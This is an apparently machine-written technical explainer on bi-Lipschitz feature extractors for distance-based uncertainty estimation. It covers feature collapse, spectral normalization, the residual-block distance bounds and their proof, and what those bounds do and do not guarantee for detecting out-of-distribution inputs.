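# Bi-Lipschitz feature extractors: spectral normalization, residual networks and gradient penalties

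## Background: feature extractors, distance bounds and feature collapse

A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor is a neural network, or the larger part of one, that roughly preserves distances, giving similar inputs similar internal representations and very different inputs very different ones. This matters for uncertainty estimation, the study of how much to trust a network's predictions, because several methods rely on the distance between an input's representation and those of the training data.

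Distance-based methods are attractive mostly because they need little compute. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still regard as the gold standard deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. But an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, whereas a distance-based method needs only one network and one pass through it.

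### Features and the output layer

A neural classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector of numbers called features, and an output layer, which turns the features into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. A 28-layer Wide ResNet that appears repeatedly in this literature takes photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 numbers), and produces a feature vector with 640 entries.

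The usual output layer is linear and computes each class's score by multiplying the features by that class's weight vector. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, point out that the confidence of such a layer depends on how far the features are from the boundary between classes, not on how close they are to the training data. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the training features cluster around (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Features at (2, 0) get scores of 2 and −2, which give the first class a probability of about 98%. Features at (20, 0), far from every training example, get scores of 20 and −20, which give it a probability that rounds to 100%.

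An output layer that measures distance avoids this. Such a layer commonly compares feature vectors using the radial basis function exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them. The function equals 1 at distance 0, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a variance with each prediction, can use this function to measure similarity. Its variance then rises towards a maximum as the features move away from those of the training set.

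That repairs only the output layer. Liu and colleagues want uncertainty to rise with the *input's* distance from the training data, so the feature extractor must also make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. If it maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, d is zero and no output layer can distinguish them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the AUROC

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data the network was trained on. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give two examples in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. Any image without a digit is OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, and any sentence about something other than the weather is OOD for a chatbot that answers weather questions.

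Experiments usually pair a familiar test set with an out-of-distribution (OOD) one, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and check whether the OOD images get higher uncertainty scores. The standard summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not mean that the probabilities are accurate.

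### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term feature collapse, which means that a feature extractor maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. The collapse is harmful when an out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets nearly the same features as familiar data.

Their toy problem shows the cause. Each input has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of the first, apart from rare random flips. The most accurate classifier uses only the first coordinate, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although 1000 is about a thousand standard deviations from any value in the training set. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second coordinate measures. A doctor would want an alarm if it were a reading in a medical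 record, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, so requiring the features to respond to every change in the input is the designer's assumption, and it can make classification harder.

A figure in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows feature collapse in a trained network. The two classes are Gaussian blobs in the plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. One grid point, well away from both blobs, is marked with a star. A network without constraints mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and the star landed on the class data. The star would therefore look like a typical member of a class if judged by distances between these features. A second network, with residual connections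 and spectral normalization, bent the grid but preserved the points' relative positions, so the star stayed away from the class data.

The line is expected, because a classifier needs only the position along the axis joining two blobs to tell them apart, and the training loss does not penalize losing the other coordinate. Since the second network has both residual connections and normalization, we cannot tell from the picture how much each contributes.

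Some training objectives even reward collapse. Deep kernel learning trains a feature extractor together with a Gaussian process, and its objective includes a penalty equal to half the logarithm of a determinant. The determinant is that of the matrix of similarities between training points, with a noise term added to the matrix. For two points with similarity k and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k². With the radial basis function above, it is almost exactly 1 when the two feature vectors are at distance 3 and about 0.01 when they are at distance 0.1, which lowers the penalty by about 2.3. As the points merge and the estimated noise goes to zero, the penalty falls without limit.

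From this, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) conclude that the objective is pathological unless something restrains the extractor, though in practice a network's limited capacity keeps the value finite. Their proof only covers training points that merge with one another. The evidence that unfamiliar inputs also merge with them comes from the picture and experiments.

Evidence that large networks discard too much slightly predates the term "feature collapse". In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its final vector consists of the 1,000 class scores and a remainder that is not used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked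 like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

It also happened with a network that had plenty of data and learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions with 100% accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. These results make feature collapse plausible but don't measure it, because they are about class scores, which are computed one step after the features and must discard most of the information in a photograph anyway.

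Feature collapse is different from neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers trained for a long time. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse as a state in which the variation within each class vanishes from the features and the class averages settle into a symmetric arrangement. Neural collapse concerns training examples of the same class, whereas feature collapse can merge any inputs, including ones from outside the training distribution (OOD). The two are related in practice, since representations close to neural collapse also make OOD inputs harder to separate.

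### Lipschitz constants and the two-sided bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3. The ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1 because it preserves distances between positive numbers and never increases any other distance. It can shrink distances to zero, since −1 and −2 both become 0. When one function feeds into another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function, so two layers with constants 2 and 3 can stretch a distance at most sixfold.

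The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks space along certain perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 2. It scales distances by 2 along the first axis, by 0.5 along the second, and by a factor between 0.5 and 2 in any other direction.

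A function f is bi-Lipschitz if such limits hold on both sides for all pairs of inputs x and y:

L1 · d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, y), with L1 above zero and L2 finite.

Here d is the distance between inputs and ‖·‖ the distance between features. In the matrix example L1 is 0.5 and L2 is 2.

The lower bound provides what this literature calls sensitivity. If the input changes, the features have to change too, which rules out feature collapse. The upper bound provides smoothness. Without it, a network could stretch distances a thousandfold, and noise of size 0.01 in a familiar image could move its features by 10. The radial basis function would then put the similarity to the clean image at practically zero, and the method would wrongly flag the noisy image as unfamiliar. Smoothness also helps a network generalize.

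An upper bound on how far a function can stretch distances does not stop it from merging different inputs. A constant function has Lipschitz constant 0 and merges all of them. A less extreme example is the one-row matrix (1 0), which keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet it sends (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same number. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general result that a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, and fewer rows than columns, has Lipschitz constant 1 and still sends some nonzero differences to zero.

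The definition also does not specify the distance d. Liu and colleagues (2020) intend a meaningful distance, such as one that reflects how similar two sentences are in meaning, and argue that the two bounds together usually push a network towards it. This is a hope about what networks learn, and the inequality does not guarantee it, because it can be checked for any distance.

Spectral normalization limits only stretching, so most of these methods get the lower bound from the residual block. The block computes x + g(x), where a shortcut carries x forward unchanged and a branch g adds a correction. In one dimension, g(x) = 0.5x gives a block that multiplies distances by 1.5, and g(x) = −0.5x gives one that halves them. The branch must be as strong as g(x) = −x to cancel the shortcut and send every input to zero. More generally, if g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the block multiplies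 distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α, as Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) state in *Invertible Residual Networks*.

### From GANs and invertible networks to uncertainty

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization both came from work on stabilizing the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces synthetic images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly can have zero gradient with respect to its input, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant makes training more stable, and this does not require a lower bound on how much the output changes. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) imposes the limit through a gradient penalty, an extra loss term on how fast the output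 changes with the input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) instead divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm.

Researchers working on invertible networks had to keep distinct inputs distinct, because a network that maps two inputs to the same output has no inverse. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) used a special architecture to do this. A year later, Behrmann and colleagues showed that an ordinary residual network becomes invertible once every branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and they used a form of spectral normalization to enforce that limit. They wanted one model that could both classify and generate images, and the two-sided distance bound was a by-product.

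In 2020 two groups turned these tools to uncertainty, and two more methods followed in 2021. Experiments with these four recur throughout the literature:

- DUQ, from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centroid, a running average of the features of that class, and uses a gradient penalty to discourage collapse.
- SNGP, from Liu and colleagues (2020), puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a residual network with spectral normalization.
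- DUE, from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), constrains the extractor in the same way but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small learned set of stand-ins for the training data.
- DDU, from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and afterwards fits one Gaussian density per class to its features.

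Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DUE and DDU as equal to deep ensembles at OOD detection, and SNGP as slightly lower. They call the ratings indicative because the underlying studies differ in architecture and dataset.

Liu and colleagues (2022) illustrate why SNGP changes both halves of the classifier by training four versions of a small residual network on "two moons", a pair of interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The plain version mapped familiar and OOD points close together. Spectral normalization alone improved the features, but the linear output layer still gave high confidence far from the crescents. With the Gaussian process alone, confidence was also high away from the data, especially near the OOD points, because the input features to the Gaussian process had collapsed. Only the version with both changes had low confidence away from the crescents. Ordinary distance is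 clearly the right measure of how unfamiliar a point in the plane is, but this is much less clear for photographs or sentences.

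## Why a residual network with contractive branches keeps inputs apart

A residual block keeps inputs apart because its shortcut preserves the difference between them and a contractive branch cannot fully cancel it. Suppose two inputs are 10 apart and the branch has α = 0.5. The branch's outputs for them then differ by at most 5. Adding these outputs to the inputs changes the distance by at most 5, so the distance after the block is between 5 and 15.

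### The proof for one block

Write the block as F(x) = x + g(x), and assume that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ α‖x − y‖ for all x and y, with α below 1. The difference between two outputs is a sum of two vectors:

F(x) − F(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The upper bound comes from the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. With a = x − y and b = g(x) − g(y), it gives

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖.

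The lower bound needs the reverse triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≥ ‖a‖ − ‖b‖. To derive it, write a as (a + b) + (−b) and apply the ordinary inequality, which gives ‖a‖ ≤ ‖a + b‖ + ‖b‖. Then

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − y‖.

*Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (Bartlett, Evans and Long, 2018) proves both bounds in a short lemma, and Liu and colleagues (2020) adapted that proof to justify SNGP.

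Neither bound can be tightened without further assumptions about g. If g(x) = −αx, the block computes (1 − α)x, which multiplies every distance by 1 − α. If g(x) = αx, the block multiplies every distance by 1 + α. A single branch can attain both bounds by multiplying the first coordinate by −α and the second by α.

Zanotta, Budinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that "contractive" applies only to the branch. The whole block can still stretch distances, so residual networks that meet the condition need not be contraction maps, although Luo and colleagues describe them that way.

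### Why the cap and the shortcut are both necessary

A plain layer with Lipschitz constant α multiplies distances by a factor between 0 and α. Adding the shortcut changes this range to between 1 − α and 1 + α, which gives the lower bound. For example, a plain layer whose weights are all zero satisfies any cap on its spectral norm but maps all inputs to the same point, while a residual block with the same weights in its branch leaves every input unchanged.

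Stacking plain layers doesn't guarantee that inputs stay apart, because the stack has no lower Lipschitz bound above zero. Its upper bound is tighter than a residual network's, however. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) derives that a chain of plain layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 has an overall constant of at most 1, while L residual blocks with branch constants capped at c can reach (1 + c)^L.

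The lower bound depends on spectral normalization as well as the shortcut. The branch g(x) = −x cancels the shortcut completely, so normalization has to keep the branch's Lipschitz constant below 1 for the lower bound to hold. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) credits SNGP's lower bound to the residual connections and its upper bound to spectral normalization, which leaves out normalization's role in the lower bound.

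α must be strictly below 1. Liu and colleagues (2022) state their version of the result for α up to and including 1, but at α = 1 the lower bound is zero and the condition allows g(x) = −x, which makes x + g(x) zero for every input. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, require α < 1 and note that a cap of 1 or more still gives an upper bound but not the two-sided guarantee.

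### An incorrect lower bound in the literature

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) give a different lower bound, 1/(1 + α) in this report's notation, in the appendix of *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, and attribute it to Behrmann and colleagues. The branch g(x) = −x/2 is a counterexample. Its α is 0.5, so by their formula distances should keep at least two thirds of their length, but the block halves them. The formula exceeds the correct bound, 1 − α, for every α between 0 and 1, because (1 − α)(1 + α) = 1 − α², which is less than 1. At α = 0.9, the formula gives 0.53 and the correct bound is 0.1.

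The original lemma is correct. Behrmann and colleagues show that F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + α and that its inverse has one of at most 1/(1 − α). The bound on the inverse implies that F multiplies distances by at least 1 − α. The expression 1/(1 + α) is a valid lower bound for the inverse, since F multiplies distances by at most 1 + α, so the appendix may have mixed up the two directions. The main results of Smith and colleagues don't depend on the exact lower bound, because they require only some positive constant.

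### Running a block backwards

The lower bound already guarantees that no two inputs share an output. For F to have an inverse on the whole space, every point z must also be the output of some input. Behrmann and colleagues establish this with an iteration that also computes the inverse. To solve x + g(x) = z, rewrite the equation as x = z − g(x), start with a guess and keep substituting:

x_{k+1} = z − g(x_k), starting from x_0 = z.

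If x is the solution, then x_{k+1} − x = g(x) − g(x_k), so each round multiplies the error by at most α. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x and z = 2, the solution is 4. The guesses are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the error halves each time.

This calculation assumes that a solution exists. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees one. Each step between guesses is at most α times as long as the previous one, so the steps shrink geometrically. Because Euclidean space has no gaps, the guesses converge to a point in the space. That point is the only solution, and any starting guess leads to it. After n rounds the error is at most αⁿ/(1 − α) times the length of the first step. In the example the first step has length 1, so the bound after three rounds is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, which equals the remaining error.

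To invert a whole network, one inverts the blocks from last to first. Behrmann and colleagues did this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found that 5 to 20 rounds per block left no visible error in the reconstructed images. Each branch contained three convolutions, so even with the largest coefficient they used, c = 0.9, its constant was at most 0.9³, or about 0.73. Twenty rounds therefore reduce the error to at most about 0.73²⁰, or 0.002, of its initial size, whereas a branch constant of 0.9 would guarantee only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) likewise reports that 10 to 20 rounds are enough in most cases.

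For distance-based uncertainty, the lower bound is more useful than invertibility. An invertible function maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs, but it can still shrink the distance between them by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, x³ is invertible on the real line, but it maps 0 and 0.01 to points only 0.000001 apart, and the ratio of output distance to input distance tends to zero as the inputs approach zero.

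### What depth does to the bounds

When blocks follow one another, their bounds multiply. The first block leaves at least a fraction 1 − α of the original distance, the second leaves at least 1 − α of that, and so on. A network of L blocks therefore satisfies

(1 − α)^L ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^L ‖x − y‖.

Some papers write L − 1 in the exponent because they count the output layer as layer L. If the branches have different constants, the power is replaced by a product with one factor for each branch.

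The two bounds move apart quickly. For 12 blocks, the number in the 28-layer Wide ResNet, they are:

| α of each branch | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 (about 0.083) | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | about 2,200 |

At α = 0.5, two inputs that start 10 apart could end up anywhere from 0.0024 to 1,300 apart. At α = 0.9, the network is still bi-Lipschitz by definition, but the guaranteed minimum distance is so small that rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic would usually erase it. To keep the bounds useful as the network gets deeper, α has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L, as in the first row.

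The lower bound (1 − α)^L is a worst case, but it can't be improved in general, because a network whose branches are all g(x) = −αx shrinks distances by exactly that factor. A trained network need not reach the bound, since every block would have to shrink the same direction by the maximum amount.

The bounds can be loose. For example, a residual block rotates the plane by 30 degrees if its branch outputs the rotated point minus the original. This branch has a Lipschitz constant of 2 sin 15°, or about 0.52. Six such blocks rotate the plane by 180 degrees, which preserves every distance exactly, but the formula guarantees only that distances change by a factor between 0.013 and 12. A tiny lower bound therefore means that the proof cannot rule out near-collapse, but it is not evidence that the network has collapsed anything.

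### Splitting a large change into small steps

Requiring every branch to be contractive limits the functions that a network of fixed depth can compute. Liu and colleagues (2022) warn that an overly strict bound pushes the network towards the identity and makes it less expressive. *Implicit Normalizing Flows* (2021) notes that a contractive block can at most double a distance, so L blocks can stretch it by a factor of at most 2^L. A network that must stretch some distance a thousandfold therefore needs at least ten blocks, however wide they are.

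Enough depth mostly removes the restriction. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is a converse to the distance bounds. It assumes that a bi-Lipschitz map h from a space to itself is differentiable, that its derivative changes at a limited rate, and that h preserves orientation, meaning that it does not turn the space into its mirror image. Then for any number m, one can write h on a ball of fixed radius as a composition of m maps, each equal to the identity plus a function whose Lipschitz constant is of order (log m)/m. The Lipschitz constant of every branch can therefore be made as small as desired by using enough blocks.

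Bartlett and colleagues' construction is easiest to follow when h maps zero to zero and has the identity as its derivative there. Define h_a(x) = h(ax)/a for a between 0 and 1. At a = 1, h_a is h. As a approaches 0, h_a magnifies h near the origin and approaches the identity. They choose a sequence of values of a that rises to 1, and each block converts the function for one value into the function for the next. Neighbouring functions are nearly equal, so each conversion is close to the identity. For a general h, they first separate out the linear part and factor it using Hardt and Ma's earlier result about matrices.

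A single residual block x + g(x) with contractive g cannot multiply its input by 7, but 12 such blocks in sequence with g(x) = 0.176x can, because 1.176¹² is about 7.

The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it or how wide each branch must be. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that gradient methods can run into difficulty. Every critical point of the squared error near the identity is a global minimum when each block is a freely adjustable function, but some are not optimal when only the weights of a fixed-size network with sigmoid-type activations can be adjusted. The theorem therefore shows that weak branches don't rule out useful features in principle, but any harm they do in practice has to be measured.

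### A sufficient condition, but not a necessary one

The branch g(x) = 6x violates the condition because its Lipschitz constant is 6, and the formula 1 − α then gives −5, which is not a useful lower bound. The block still keeps inputs apart, since it computes 7x. The branch g(x) = −x has a constant of only 1, but its block maps every input to 0. Whether a block keeps inputs apart depends on the direction of the branch's contribution as well as its size, and a Lipschitz constant measures only the size.

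Strong monotonicity requires the dot product of F(x) − F(y) with x − y to be at least μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0, so the outputs must differ in roughly the same direction as the inputs. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ is at least μ‖x − y‖. The block 7x satisfies the condition with μ = 7, and any block with a contractive branch satisfies it with μ = 1 − α. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) proves a version that gives both an upper and a lower bound, and *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) uses strong monotonicity to build residual layers.

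Even strong monotonicity is not necessary for keeping inputs apart. The map from x to −x preserves every distance, although it reverses the direction of every difference between inputs. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) proves that no stack of residual blocks with contractive branches can compute this map on the real line. Such a block can't reverse the order of two numbers, so any stack of them is an increasing function. In higher dimensions the blocks can't produce a mirror image, which is why the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires h to preserve orientation. They consider this requirement harmless for learning features. Flipping the sign of one feature, for example, reverses the orientation without losing any information.

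The condition isn't necessary, so a network that violates it may or may not collapse inputs. The evidence from trained networks is ambiguous. Behrmann and colleagues trained residual networks without the constraint and tried to invert them with the fixed-point iteration. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the iteration recovered the images almost exactly. On CIFAR-10 it failed completely, and they concluded that the CIFAR-10 networks are not invertible.

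Fixed-point iteration can diverge even when a residual layer has an inverse, so its failure does not prove that the layer merges inputs. For example, with g(x) = 6x and z = 7, the equation x + g(x) = z has the solution x = 1, but iterating x ← z − g(x) from x = 7 gives −35, then 217, and continues to grow in magnitude. Behrmann and colleagues found that roughly two thirds of the layers in the unconstrained CIFAR-10 networks had largest singular values clearly above 1. The guarantee for contractive branches therefore does not cover those networks, but we can't tell from this which inputs they merge, if any.

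### What the proof assumes

Besides α < 1, the result for a whole network depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The input and output of each block must have the same dimension, since otherwise x + g(x) is undefined. A feature extractor that reduces the dimension falls outside the proof.
- The shortcut must carry x unchanged. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) notes that when a block changes the dimension, some other map has to replace the shortcut, and that map must preserve distances itself.
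- The constant α must be a true bound on the whole branch, including its activation functions and any other operations in it. An estimate that comes out too low is not enough. Behrmann and colleagues knew that their training procedure could underestimate spectral norms, so they computed the largest singular values by a more exact method after training and found them all below 1. Many uncertainty methods don't attempt to meet this condition, and Smith and colleagues report that they typically use coefficients between 3 and 6.
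- The bound must hold for unfamiliar inputs too. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) states it only for pairs of in-distribution inputs, which would leave out the distance from a familiar input to an unfamiliar one. The omission is harmless if the bound comes from the spectral norms of the weights, because those limit the branch everywhere.
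- Any layer before the first block must also keep inputs apart. Zanotta and colleagues encode each coordinate using sines and cosines, which repeat, so by themselves they could give two different positions the same code. They therefore add the coordinate itself to the code.
- The same norm must measure distances between inputs, distances between features and the constant α. Jiang and colleagues use Euclidean distance throughout. Liu and colleagues allow a general input distance d, but the triangle inequality applies to ‖x − y‖, the length of the difference between the two input vectors. For images, this means that the proof preserves distances between arrays of pixel values, whether or not those distances match what the pictures show.

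## What a two-sided distance bound implies for detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a feature extractor satisfies the two-sided bound exactly for every pair of inputs, then inputs that are sufficiently far apart stay far apart in feature space, as Smith and colleagues put it. The constants determine how far apart the inputs must be. The main example below is a network of 12 residual blocks with α = 0.5, for which L1 is 1/4,096 and L2 is about 130.

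### How far away an input must be

The radial basis function exp(−d²/2) gives two inputs a similarity of about 0.01 when the distance d between their features is about 3, which is low enough to count them as dissimilar. The lower bound guarantees this separation only for inputs at least 3 × 4,096, or about 12,000, apart, though closer inputs may also reach it.

If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image range from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between two images is √3,072, or about 55, between a black image and a white one. This is too small for the guarantee to apply to any pair of images at α = 0.5. At α = 1/12, where L1 is 0.35, a distance of about 9 is enough.

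Changing the kernel doesn't help much. Most kernels divide the feature distance by a number called the length scale before computing the similarity. Liu and colleagues (2022) set it to 2 in SNGP, which doubles the required input distance to about 24,000. A shorter length scale reduces that distance, but it also makes slightly altered familiar inputs look unfamiliar. For a similarity of at least 0.9, features must lie within 0.46 length scales of each other, and the upper bound guarantees this only if the inputs are 130 times closer than that. Inputs must therefore be about 3.5 million times farther apart to guarantee that they look dissimilar than to guarantee that they look similar, whatever the length scale. Between those two distances, the bounds guarantee neither.

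Liu and colleagues also derive a classifier's ideal prediction for an input that may be unfamiliar. They assume that an unfamiliar input could have any label and look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. This prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's ordinary prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weights are the probabilities that the input is familiar and unfamiliar, respectively. For example, if a ten-class classifier gives "cat" 90% and the input has an even chance of being familiar, the weighted average gives "cat" 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%.

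This derivation concerns the probability that an input is familiar, and Liu and colleagues argue only informally that distance from the training data is a good substitute for it. They also acknowledge that the worst-case assumption is conservative. For example, if a classifier trained on trucks is given a picture of a pickup truck, "truck" is a sensible guess, and assigning equal probabilities to all classes would discard that information.

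A further theorem from the same paper connects SNGP to this ideal. As an input moves infinitely far from the training data, the lower bound forces its features to do the same. Its similarity to every training example then goes to zero, the Gaussian process returns its maximum variance and a mean of zero, and the class probabilities become equal, or nearly so, depending on how SNGP computes them. Any L1 above zero is enough, even 10⁻¹², because the theorem concerns only the limit. Images cannot approach that limit because their pixel values are bounded. The proof also assumes exact similarities. SNGP approximates them with about a thousand random cosine functions, so the computed similarity of distant inputs fluctuates around zero, typically by about 0.03.

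### The order of distances

A detector has to rank inputs, so the order of the distances matters more than their size. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the input's distance from the training data. They define this distance as the average distance to the training examples, while *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest training example.

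Distance to the nearest training point is a better measure of unfamiliarity than average distance to the training data. Suppose the training data form two equal clusters on a line, at −10 and 10. The average distance is 10 at every point between them, so by that measure the empty midpoint is as familiar as the centre of a cluster. A Gaussian process with a suitable length scale gives the midpoint a higher variance, as it should. The Gaussian process therefore fails the definition based on average distance, even though Liu and colleagues present it as the classic model that satisfies it.

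The two-sided bound guarantees a monotonic relationship under neither definition. Take one training example and two test inputs, a nearer one at distance a and a further one at distance b. The features of the nearer input may end up as far as L2·a from those of the training example, and the features of the further input may end up as close as L1·b. The further input is certain to stay further only if L1·b exceeds L2·a, which means

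b/a > L2/L1 = (1.5/0.5)¹² = 3¹² = 531,441.

Images never reach this ratio either. With 256 brightness levels, two distinct images differ by at least 1/255 in a single number, and their distance is at most about 55. The largest distance is about 14,000 times the smallest, so the bound cannot guarantee which of two altered images stays closer to the original. At α = 1/12, the required ratio falls to about 7.4. A 12-block network would need an α of about 0.03 or less to guarantee the order whenever one input is twice as far away as the other.

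Even a bi-Lipschitz map with mild distortion can reverse the order of distances from the training data. Suppose the training data is at the origin and the map is a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so L2/L1 is only 4. The distance of a familiar test input at (1, 0) increases from 1 to 2, while the distance of an OOD input at (0, 3) decreases from 3 to 1.5. If all familiar test inputs were near (1, 0) and all OOD inputs near (0, 3), the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

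Preserving the order doesn't require a lower bound, either. If the training data is at 0 on the real line, the map x³ preserves the order of inputs by distance from the data but has no positive L1.

### Worst-case constants and typical pairs

However, L1 and L2 describe the worst pairs, and a trained network may distort most pairs far less. The usual worst-case measure of distortion multiplies the largest stretch by the largest shrinkage, which gives L2/L1 when L1 and L2 are as tight as possible. In *Measures of distortion for machine learning*, Vankadara and von Luxburg (2018) prove that one misplaced point can keep this measure high however many other points a map leaves undistorted. For example, if a map preserves 9,999 distances and shrinks one to a tenth, the worst-case distortion is 10.

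They propose rescaling the ratios of new to old distances so that they average 1, then taking the mean squared deviation from 1. In the same example this gives about 0.00008. Their measure also gives more weight to pairs that are more probable under the data distribution. That makes sense for judging a map of familiar data, but detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, and the training distribution gives such pairs little or no weight. Low average distortion on the training set is therefore weak evidence of low distortion for these pairs.

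There is strong evidence that the usual upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant are loose. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares an upper bound, the product of the Lipschitz constants of all layers, with a lower bound, the largest gradient norm at any training input. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

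The true value seems to be near the low estimate. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the low and high estimates were 136 and 389, and a search over a million points across the whole input region gave 144. For a ResNet-18, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradient norms. Gradient norms at these blends were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.

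These results concern only L2, in networks trained without spectral normalization. They do not show that L1 is equally pessimistic, and gradients alone could not show it. For example, the map from x to (cos x, sin x) wraps a line around a circle. Its gradient has norm 1 everywhere, so it almost exactly preserves the distance between neighbouring points, but it sends 0 and 2π to the same point. A large gradient proves that a network stretches some distance, but a network with moderate gradients everywhere can still merge two distant inputs.

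Whether real extractors keep unfamiliar inputs separate from familiar ones therefore has to be measured, ideally by checking whether they preserve the order of distances. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses the Spearman correlation to compare the ranking of input distances with the ranking of feature distances, but only for the closest 25% of input pairs. This restriction is sensible for kernel methods because the similarity of distant pairs is close to zero whatever their order.

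### Which distance the bound preserves

For images, the proof shows that the extractor preserves pixel distance, which matches meaning poorly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range changes it by 5.5, but painting a small object over a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, with each colour value changing by half the range, changes it by only about 3.5. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel changes it by 55, because every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black.

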